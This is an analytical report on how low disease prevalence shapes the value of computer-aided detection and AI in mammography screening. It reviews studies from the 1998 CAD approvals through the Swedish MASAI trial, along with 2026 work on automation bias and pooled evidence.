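Some warnings about an aid's mistakes may still be useful despite these results. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which describing CAD as more fallible reduced people's reliance on it. In the disclosure experiment, people learned how many cancers the aid would find but not how many of its marks would be false. A statement such as "about one mark in six is on a cancer" would be more useful for deciding what to do about a mark, but the experiment did not test one.

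### Changing the prevalence that people see in feedback

Another approach is to change people's expectations about prevalence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, only one of which increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy added short bursts of common targets with feedback to long periods of rare targets without feedback, but false alarms also increased.

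Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and compete for small prizes. In their field experiment, 290 labellers judged whether white blood cells were blasts. The platform treated two thirds of the images as unlabelled, and 20% of these showed blasts. The remaining third had known answers, and labellers received feedback on them. Blasts appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some labellers and 50% for others. The platform mixed both kinds of image together.

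When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual labellers missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled set and gave false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer blasts and gave more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer.

The prevalence in the unlabelled set stayed at 20%, but labellers in the 50% condition saw more blasts overall, with a prevalence of 30% across both kinds of image. Their prizes also depended only on the feedback images, so saying "yes" more readily was a sensible way to win. The experiment shows that the combination of feedback, overall prevalence and prizes changes people's decisions, but it cannot separate their effects.

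Whether the change is an improvement depends on the relative cost of the errors. Let p be the true prevalence and q the prevalence in feedback. If people fully adopt the most accurate criterion for q, that criterion is best in practice when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = [(1 − p)/p] × [q/(1 − q)]

When the true prevalence is 20%, feedback at a prevalence of 50% suits someone who considers a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm. When the true prevalence is 0.4%, as in breast screening, the same feedback would suit someone who considers a miss 249 times as bad. A hospital that considered a miss 50 times as bad would want feedback at about 17%. People usually adjust less than the formula assumes, so the hospital would have to measure how its staff respond.

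Epping and colleagues also reduced misses without changing the feedback. Some labellers gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers corrected these with the formula

corrected log odds = α × original log odds + β

The researchers used the feedback images, whose answers they knew, to estimate α, which makes probabilities more or less extreme, and β, which moves them all up or down. They corrected each labeller's probabilities, averaged nine of them for each image and then corrected the average. With feedback at 20% prevalence, this group judgement missed about 9% of blasts and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Correcting only the individual labellers' probabilities, and not the average, was worse and missed about 60%.

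None of the labellers had an AI aid, so it is uncertain whether either method would work for people with one. Balanced feedback would probably still make them more willing to say "yes". But at low prevalence this could make an aid less useful, because in the earlier example, accepting all the aid's objections to "no" answers lowered the neutral person's accuracy more than the cautious person's.

Balanced feedback could also teach people to trust the aid's alarms too much, because the alarms are correct more often in a balanced set than in practice. Training could avoid this by giving balanced feedback only on answers that people make before seeing the aid, and by teaching them about its alarms at the prevalence they will face at work.

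Correcting probabilities afterwards avoids that problem because it does not change what people see, but it requires enough positive cases with known answers to estimate the correction. At a prevalence of 0.4%, a set of 1,000 ordinary mammograms would contain about four cancers. Adding more cancers would make the estimate more precise, but it could change how people read the images.

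## Computer-aided detection in American mammography

Kunar simulated her CAD marks, but American radiologists had been using real ones for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker in June 1998, according to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER*. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for CAD by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. By then, a large study of ordinary screening had found more false alarms with CAD and no clear gain in cancers detected.

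### How the software worked

Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reproduces the FDA's 2002 summary of the evidence for MammoReader, a competing system. MammoReader scanned X-ray films and searched the digital images for clusters of calcifications (specks of calcium) and for masses or distorted tissue. The radiologist read the films first, then looked at small copies on a screen, where crosshairs marked possible masses and outlines marked possible clusters.

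The marks were meant only to add recalls. If a radiologist had already decided to recall a woman, the absence of a mark was not supposed to change that decision. This is the "either" rule from the earlier worked example, except that the radiologist could reject a mark.

Radiologists had to reject nearly all the marks. MammoReader made 1,099 marks on 300 consecutive screening exams, almost four per woman, and the company assumed that virtually all were false. In a separate set of women with cancer, it marked 83% of the cancers that radiologists could locate. At a prevalence of 0.55%, that works out to about 800 false marks for every cancer marked. Radiologists would have found most of those cancers without the software.

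### What the approval studies measured

MammoReader's developer measured benefit and harm in different groups of women. The benefit study used 327 women who all had cancer, a prevalence of 100%. Radiologists reviewed the last mammogram each woman had before the one that led to her diagnosis. These earlier mammograms had been read as negative, and the radiologists judged whether they would have recalled the women. In their judgement, the software had marked a lesion worth acting on in 23% of the women, on average 14 months before diagnosis. The FDA warned that this figure might be too high because the radiologists knew where the cancer had later appeared.

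The harm study used the 300 consecutive exams, which probably included only one or two cancers. Ten radiologists each read half of them with the software and half without, and the recall rate was 18.1% with it and 15.1% without. The FDA called the increase acceptable. But neither study measured both extra cancers detected and extra false alarms in the same group, so neither showed how many false alarms the software would add in screening for each extra cancer it helped find.

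Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that ImageChecker increased the number of cancers found from about 80 to almost 88 out of every 100. Elmore and Carney, in *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, later pointed out that it was difficult to move from the enriched, retrospective tests behind FDA approval to actual screening.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* was not an approval study, but it shows how much an enriched test set can overstate an aid's benefit. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them (26%) with cancer. With CAD, their hit rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and their false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 23.9%, which meant about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. At 0.55% prevalence, the same changes in these rates would produce 128 extra false alarms for each extra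 cancer found.

Two details of the MammoReader studies also gave reason for caution. The software marked 74% of the earlier lesions that all three radiologists would have acted on, but only 46% of those that just one would have, so it was best at marking the lesions radiologists were least likely to miss. In the recall test, radiologists did not know whether they would get marks until they had finished their own reading. In a clinic that used CAD for everyone, they would always know beforehand, and the eye-tracking work Kunar cites suggests they might then search less of the image.

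### Results in ordinary screening

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the 2007 study of ordinary screening. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, describes its results and the reaction to them. Fenton's team examined records from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. The records covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time.

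| Seven adopting facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| PPV | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. The changes in specificity, PPV and biopsy rate were statistically significant, but the rise in hit rate was not. Only 156 of the cancers were in women screened with CAD, so a simple 95% confidence interval for the change in hit rate runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

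The table treats the 3.6-point gain in sensitivity as real. It applies that gain and the 3.0-point rise in the false-alarm rate to 100,000 mammograms at a prevalence of about 0.55%, the figure across all 43 facilities, and then to a test set in which half the cases are positive.

| Per 100,000 mammograms | 0.55% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 550 | 50,000 |
| Extra cancers found | 20 | 1,800 |
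| Extra false alarms | 2,980 | 1,500 |
| Change in accuracy | −3.0 points | +0.3 points |

The crossover prevalence is 3.0/6.6, or about 45%, which is more than 80 times the prevalence in screening. The recorded number of cancers found rose by 5 per 100,000 rather than 20 because the women screened with CAD happened to have slightly fewer cancers.

Fenton's team followed this with a larger study of 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD (MDedge, *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*, 2011). NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at the adopting facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the hit rate did not change. That is about 500 extra false alarms per 100,000 mammograms with no extra cancers detected, which lowers accuracy at any realistic prevalence. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a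 correct negative were 13% lower with CAD, while the odds of detecting a cancer were 6% higher, though the latter difference was not significant. The two studies are only partly independent, because both used records from the same research consortium and their years overlap.

### How much worse is a missed cancer?

In the 2007 figures, each extra cancer found came with about 151 extra false alarms, so CAD was worth using only if a miss was at least 151 times as bad as a false alarm.

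In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) inferred this ratio from how readily radiologists in a large trial recalled women, assuming that the radiologists' cut-off was the best one. Their preferred estimate was 162, and other calculations gave values from 66 to 227. At 162, CAD was just worth using, because the 20 extra cancers would justify about 3,200 false alarms and it caused 2,980. At 66, they would justify only about 1,300. The method also cannot show whether radiologists recall too many women, for instance because they fear being sued. If they do, the true ratio would be lower.

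The uncertainty about the hit rate matters even more. A ratio of a little over 50 would be enough if CAD really raised the hit rate by 10 points, but no ratio would be enough if CAD did not raise it at all.

The value of CAD also depends on which cancers it helps find. After the seven facilities adopted it, radiologists found 34% more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and 12% fewer invasive cancers, though neither change was statistically significant. Stephen Feig, a radiologist, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these tumours may grow too slowly ever to be diagnosed, or that regular screening would catch them at an early invasive stage anyway. If Fenton is right, missing one of these tumours is less harmful than missing a typical cancer, and the extra false alarms are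 harder to justify.

### The case for the software

Some single centres reported much better results. Freer and Ulissey studied 12,860 women in 2001. The radiologists recorded an opinion before and after seeing the software's marks. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49, an increase of 19.5%. That is about 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds that the radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks, so they were not accepting them blindly. But they knew the marks were coming and may have been less careful in their first reading, and the study did not count cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

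In 2008, Matthew Gromet published results from a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, that had replaced double reading with one radiologist using CAD. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports that the first reader in double reading had a hit rate of 81.4% and recalled 10.2% of women, while a single reader with CAD had a hit rate of 90.4% and recalled 10.6%. The same nine radiologists worked under both arrangements.

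That comparison probably favours CAD. Under double reading, the second radiologist caught some cancers that the first one missed. No second radiologist checked the one using CAD, so that radiologist's misses counted only if the cancer was found another way. The cancer detection rate avoids this problem, and it rose only from 4.12 to 4.20 per 1,000. But it also depends on how many of the women had cancer.

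The next table applies the changes in each study to 100,000 mammograms at the same prevalence, 0.55%.

| | Rise in hit rate (points) | Rise in false-alarm rate (points) | Extra cancers found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, 2007 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 20 | 2,980 | 151 |
| Enriched test set | 9.8 | 7.0 | 54 | 6,940 | 128 |
| Freer and Ulissey | 16.3 | 1.1 | 90 | 1,140 | 13 |
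| Gromet | 9.0 | 0.4 | 50 | 390 | 8 |

Supporters of CAD also attacked the 2007 study. Only seven facilities had adopted the software, and they used it on 7% of the study's mammograms. Yee notes that radiologists in the study had read an average of 821 mammograms with CAD, compared with 13,201 in Charlotte. Fenton answered that the facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months changed the results little, and that the effects did not fade with time.

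A more technical objection concerned the study's main conclusion, that CAD made radiologists less accurate overall. Fenton's team measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader finds a mammogram with cancer more suspicious than one without. It was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* (2007), the imaging researcher Robert Nishikawa objected that this comparison mixed the seven facilities that adopted CAD with 36 others that had different patients and radiologists. The team had adjusted for such differences, but Nishikawa thought the curve looked wrong.

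The adopting facilities' figures partly support that objection. By the equal-width formula, their d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, which shows no sign of the large loss of discrimination that the ROC areas imply. But with so few cancers, the true change could be as much as 0.3 in either direction.

The best-designed study in CAD's favour was British. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women at three English centres. For most of the women, two radiologists read the mammogram in the usual way, and a single radiologist also read it with CAD. Of 227 cancers, the two readers found 199 and the single reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with a single reader using CAD.

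A screening service could therefore save most of a second radiologist's time, but with about 500 extra recalls per 100,000 women. That might be worthwhile for a service short of radiologists. However, the trial did not test a single reader without CAD, so it does not show how much the software helped, which is what American practices that had only ever used one reader needed to know.

### How much prevalence explains

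Low prevalence explains why CAD reduced accuracy. In every row of the comparison table, CAD added more false alarms than cancer detections. A second radiologist would also reduce accuracy. In Charlotte, double reading found 34 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms than the first reader alone but led to 1,700 more recalls, or 49 false alarms for each extra cancer. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a screening aid.

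The number of false alarms per extra cancer ranges from 8 to 151. The table uses the same prevalence throughout, so the differences must come from the software, how radiologists used it, or the design of the studies.

In the 2007 study, the marks seem to have added little information. If radiologists at the seven facilities had recalled more women without CAD, until their false-alarm rate reached 12.8%, their expected hit rate would have been about 84.4%, or about 83% with the slope of 0.6 that Wolfe's team finds in search tasks. With CAD, the hit rate was 84.0%. CAD may have done little more than make radiologists more willing to recall women, which a change in recall policy could have done without the expense of software.

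Differences between facilities are a weaker explanation for this result, because it comes from comparing the same seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD, and their patients and radiologists changed little. These facilities started with a slightly higher specificity than the other 36 (90.2% compared with 89.2%), so a drift back towards the average may account for about one of the three percentage points by which it later fell. Something else could also have changed at these facilities when they adopted CAD.

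Misuse of CAD could also have hidden a benefit. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, told Diagnostic Imaging of anecdotal reports that some radiologists looked at the marks first. Radiologists who did that, or who dismissed a suspicious area because CAD hadn't marked it, could miss cancers they would have found without CAD. The radiologist Wendie Berg suggested in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that colleagues might have grown complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marked less reliably than calcifications.

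CAD did no better with digital mammography, which removed the need to scan films. Its defenders had argued that scanning held the software back, and that the software had improved since the earlier studies. Across 625,625 digital mammograms from American practices between 2003 and 2009, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD, and their false-alarm rates were almost the same, at 8.4% with it and 8.6% without. An aid that changes neither rate makes no difference at any prevalence, so the lack of benefit must come from the marks themselves or from what radiologists did with them.

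## Current AI in breast screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), fewer than 1% of the women had breast cancer, about the same prevalence as in the American studies of CAD. Radiologists with AI support still found 29% more cancers than radiologists using standard double reading, with almost no increase in false alarms, so an aid can help even when prevalence is low. Other recent studies have found smaller benefits, no benefit, or harm.

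### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the recalls and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

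| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| PPV | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group and raised seven more false alarms. The true change in false alarms could be from about 70 fewer to 85 more, but even 85 more would be about one false alarm per extra cancer, compared with about 151 per extra cancer with CAD in the 2007 American study.

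Accuracy would have hidden this benefit. Counting false alarms and interval cancers as the errors, screening was 98.4% accurate in both groups.

The hit rate rose by 6.7 points, but part of that rise may come from how researchers count cancers. Screen-detected and interval cancers totaled about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, though random assignment should have made those totals nearly equal. Chance may explain some of the gap. The AI probably also helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than two years. Those cancers count as hits in the AI group, but similar cancers in the control group aren't counted as misses because they stay hidden. If the control group's total is right for both groups, the AI group's hit rate was about 77%.

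The value of finding the extra cancers depends on whether they would have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, and most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists found three cases of low-grade DCIS in each group, so the abnormalities least likely to progress do not account for the increase. If AI led to earlier diagnosis of dangerous cancers, radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds, but the published results do not cover those rounds.

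The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result is within the 20% limit, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

### Sorting mammograms before anyone reads them

Transpara, the AI system in the trial, gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall every woman whose score was in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

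*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports the results by score for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 | Radiologists per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | 1 |
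| 10, below the top 1% | 2,385 | 72 | 30.2 | 2 |
| Top 1% | 490 | 136 | 277.6 | 2 |

The AI score divided a low-prevalence population into groups with very different prevalences before anyone looked at an image. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,000 women with the lowest scores and more than one in four with the highest. The highest-scoring group made up 1.2% of the women and accounted for 56% of the cancers found.

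These figures count only the cancers that were found, so they understate prevalence. In earlier studies, the same software gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. If that was also true in MASAI, the prevalence at scores of 1 to 9 was about 1.9 per 1,000, of which radiologists found 1.0.

The sorting saves work because a second reading is far more likely to find an extra cancer in some groups than in others. According to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or roughly a tenth more. If a second radiologist added a tenth in every group, there would be one extra cancer for about every 150 second readings at a score of 10, but only one for every 50,000 at scores of 1 to 7. The trial gave up nearly all the second readings at low scores, which cut the total number of readings by 44%. At the 50 mammograms an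 hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this saved about 970 hours of a radiologist's time.

Sorting also changes how much evidence a radiologist should require. The hit and false-alarm rates in the control group give a d′ of about 2.8 by the equal-width formula. A radiologist with that d′, and with evidence independent of the AI's, should set the cut-off about 2.1 standard deviations lower for a score of 10 than for a score of 1 to 7. This difference doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that weighting is the same for both groups and cancels out.

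Lång and colleagues designed the trial to show radiologists the scores, hoping this would prevent false alarms on low-risk mammograms and misses on high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues call this influence a "beneficial bias" and cite work by Wolfe and others on the low-prevalence effect. The scheme makes some use of that effect, because radiologists become more cautious about flagging the mammograms least likely to show cancer.

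The recall rates, 1.2% for scores of 1 to 9 and 14.5% for a score of 10, fit this account. But radiologists with a fixed cut-off would also have recalled more women from the high-score group, because those women's mammograms look more suspicious. To isolate the effect of knowing the score, a trial would have to sort mammograms the same way and hide the scores from some radiologists. MASAI changed the number of readers, the scores, the marks and the recall instruction at once.

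Radiologists did not just follow the AI. Despite the instruction about the top 1%, they recalled only 39% of those women, and 72% of those they recalled had cancer. Recalling all of the top 1% automatically would have added about 300 recalls to the 861 in this part of the trial.

The benefit of AI may have grown as radiologists gained experience with it. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 20% more cancers with AI, compared with 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the AI as they saw its alarms confirmed. Chance probably contributed, since the detection rate in the control group was lower among women screened later.

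### The same software with a single reader

American practices normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI cannot save them a second reading. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a 2026 Johns Hopkins Medicine study, led by Emily Ambinder, that used a slightly later version of Transpara. Ambinder's team compared 21,630 screening exams from before the hospital adopted the software with 24,520 from afterwards.

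| | MASAI | Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomised groups | Before and after adoption |
| Images | Standard mammograms | Tomosynthesis (X-rays combined into thin slices) |
| Readers without AI | Two | One |
| Readers with AI | One or two, depending on score | One |
| Share of exams in highest-risk group | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Recall rate, without and with AI | 1.9%, 2.1% | 12.3%, 12.8% |
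| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 5.0, 6.4 | 6.7, 7.0 |

Neither change at Johns Hopkins was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a benefit as large as MASAI's. A simple 95% confidence interval for the change in cancers found runs from about 1.2 fewer to 1.8 more per 1,000 women, which includes MASAI's gain of 1.4. If we take the averages at face value, the AI came with about 16 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. That ratio is close to Freer and Ulissey's for CAD and far lower than the 2007 study's.

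The AI sorted the American women well by risk. Radiologists found 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women in the low-risk group, 8.4 in the intermediate group and 98 in the elevated group. But they still recalled 8.5% of the low-risk women. These recalls, about 1,280, made up two fifths of the total and led to eight of the 171 cancer diagnoses.

Those recalls produced about 159 false alarms for each cancer, very close to the 162 at which a recall is just worthwhile by Abbey and colleagues' preferred estimate. Ending all recalls of low-risk women would therefore do about as much good as harm. Ending only the least suspicious of them would probably do better, and would be closer to what the Swedish researchers wanted their radiologists to do. So one plausible reason for the different results is that the American radiologists had useful information about prevalence but made little use of it. Starting recall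 rates also differed, and radiologists who already recall one woman in eight may leave fewer visible cancers for an AI to point out than those who recall one in fifty.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered, and other research on single reading and tomosynthesis is more favourable. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection Without Increasing Recall* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective study of more than 100,000 tomosynthesis exams, in which radiologists with AI found more cancers without a higher recall rate. The radiologist's training may matter too. In a study that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) covered in July, an AI workflow mainly benefited general radiologists, and breast specialists showed no significant change in cancers found or PPV.

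### Reweighting an enriched test set

Screening trials need tens of thousands of women because cancers are so rare. An enriched test set avoids this, but its PPV and recall rate describe a population that no screening service sees. Researchers can correct those figures by giving each case a weight. If π is the prevalence in the test set and p the prevalence in screening, the weights are

weight of a positive case = p/π

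weight of a negative case = (1 − p)/(1 − π)

The French study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used this method. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, they saw the annotations of a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI system, and then made the final decision. The researchers scored each breast separately, which gave 1,760 decisions and a prevalence of 21%. To represent screening at 0.6% prevalence, each decision on a breast with cancer has a weight of 0.029, and each of the others has a weight of 1.26.

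This is equivalent to applying the hit and false-alarm rates from the test set to the new prevalence. The final decisions had a hit rate of 90.7% and a false-alarm rate of 16.4% when a radiologist read first, compared with 85.2% and 20.5% when the AI read first.

| Per 1,000 screens at 0.6% prevalence | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 6 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| False alarms | 163 | 203 |
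| Recall rate | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| PPV, as published | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| PPV, from the rates above | 3.2% | 2.5% |

The published PPVs do not quite match the study's own hit and false-alarm rates, which imply a larger gap.

Putting the AI first instead of a radiologist lowered the hit rate and raised the false-alarm rate. This order was worse at every prevalence, so low prevalence did not turn a benefit into a harm. At 50% prevalence, the same rates would make the team 87% accurate with a radiologist first and 82% accurate with the AI first.

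The AI's cut-off explains much of this. The researchers set it so that the AI would find about as many cancers as the average human first reader, and at that setting its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. A more conservative cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

Second readers handled the AI's mistakes relatively well. After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first as when a human did. Second readers also made more corrections when they knew who or what had read first. They raised specificity from the AI's 71.5% to 79.5%, but this was still lower than when a human read first.

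### What the weights leave out

Reweighting assumes that readers would make the same decisions if cancers were rare. But in the French test set, 45% of first readers' positive calls were correct, and second readers accepted half of the false ones. At 0.6% prevalence, the same hit and false-alarm rates would make only 1.8% of positive calls correct. Second readers who got used to that would presumably reject many more positive calls, including correct ones. The gap of 40 recalls per 1,000 might therefore shrink in practice, but reweighting can't be used to estimate by how much.

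Results from routine screening suggest that the problem is large. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* gives figures for radiologists as first readers of more than 250,000 mammograms in southern Denmark.

| First readers | Hit rate | Specificity | d′ | Criterion | Positive calls per 1,000 at 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French test set | 84.3% | 84.5% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 159 |
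| Danish routine screening | 63.7% | 97.8% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 26 |

The equal-width formulas give the two groups a fairly similar ability to tell cases apart but very different cut-offs. Even after reweighting, the French first readers would call about six times as many mammograms positive as the Danish first readers.

Prevalence is probably only part of the reason. The French readers knew that their decisions would not send anyone to hospital, and national habits differ. Screening had detected every cancer in the French set, whereas the Danish researchers also counted cancers diagnosed in the following two years, some of which may not have been visible on the mammogram. Weighting cannot correct for this either, since it only changes how much each case in the set counts.

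AI systems do not become more cautious during a run of healthy women, so enrichment should distort their results less. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and found that accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, varied widely. Whether a study used an enriched set or consecutive women explained none of that variation. This is reassuring about tests of the software, but it does not show how radiologists will behave when they use it.

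### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action*, a study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, shows that an AI's mistakes can badly affect experienced readers. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results.

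Two thirds of the women had cancer, and the set contained unusually many AI mistakes. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images (0.44 compared with 0.47), which Taib's team takes as a sign of reduced search. But a fall of about 6% in fixations seems small beside the loss of nearly half the hits, so readers may also have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

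Surprisingly, median specificity on the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Seeing a false mark seems to have made readers less likely to recall the woman. The AI attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who already suspected that spot. Alternatively, readers may have been more cautious about recalling anyone in the second round, which would reduce both hits and false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

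Changing the prevalence weights would not alter the fall in hit rate from 71% to 39%, because it concerns only cancers that the AI missed. Its effect on screening depends on how common those cancers are. Suppose prevalence is 0.6% and the AI misses a tenth of cancers. The 32-point fall would then cause one extra miss for about every 5,200 women screened. Readers would offset this by finding 3.6 percentage points more of the cancers that the AI did mark. If the AI missed 35% of cancers, as in the test set, they would need to find 17 points more. These figures are rough because they treat medians as averages.

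AI may miss more than a tenth of cancers. At Johns Hopkins the AI missed 15 of 171 cancers, or 9%, but that count leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In Ciurescu and colleagues' pooled estimate, AI reading alone missed 27% of cancers.

The fall in the hit rate could also be larger in practice. In the test set, the AI correctly cleared six mammograms and missed cancer on 14, so readers had good reason not to be reassured by the absence of a correct mark. In screening, an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal, so a radiologist who has seen thousands of them has much more reason to trust the absence of a mark and may search less carefully. However, Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the participants had little experience of using AI, and people who know a system's weaknesses might compensate for them.

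An enriched study can also favour AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Their overall accuracy was higher with AI, although the researchers found no evidence of a difference in average hit rate or specificity. Both experiments had far more cancers than screening does, so prevalence alone cannot explain their opposite results. The share of cases the AI gets wrong matters at least as much as prevalence.

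MASAI's workflow offered some protection because radiologists finished their own reading before turning on the AI's marks. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends the same habit to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads*. The protection was only partial because MASAI's radiologists could see a low risk score from the start.

### The pattern across studies

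*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens. It excluded test sets with a prevalence above 10% unless the researchers had reweighted the results. In the table, a ratio above 1 means more cancers found or more recalls with AI, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| How the service uses AI | Ratio of cancers found | Ratio of recalls |
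|---|---|---|
| All studies | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |
| AI sorts mammograms | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| AI replaces one reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |

On average, AI neither helped nor hurt detection, and of these uses, only sorting clearly affected recalls. In two other studies, radiologists simply saw the AI's marks. The pooled results suggest that they found 31% more cancers with the marks, but the interval runs from 10% fewer to 91% more.

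Recalling fewer women is an improvement only if it doesn't cause too many cancers to be missed. In one Swedish study in the review, the AI cleared low-scoring women without a human reading their mammograms. The recall rate fell from 3.6% to 2.8%, but the number of cancers found also fell, from 8.6 to 8.2 per 1,000. The change avoided about 18 false alarms for each additional cancer missed. Accuracy rose, but anyone who thinks a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the original arrangement.

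The rule for combining decisions also matters. A German study simulated the "either" rule with the AI and one radiologist. The cancer detection rate was the same as with ordinary double reading, 6.4 per 1,000, but the recall rate nearly doubled, from 13% to 25%. The 25% figure is an upper limit, because the simulation left out the consensus meeting at which radiologists would have dismissed some of the alarms.

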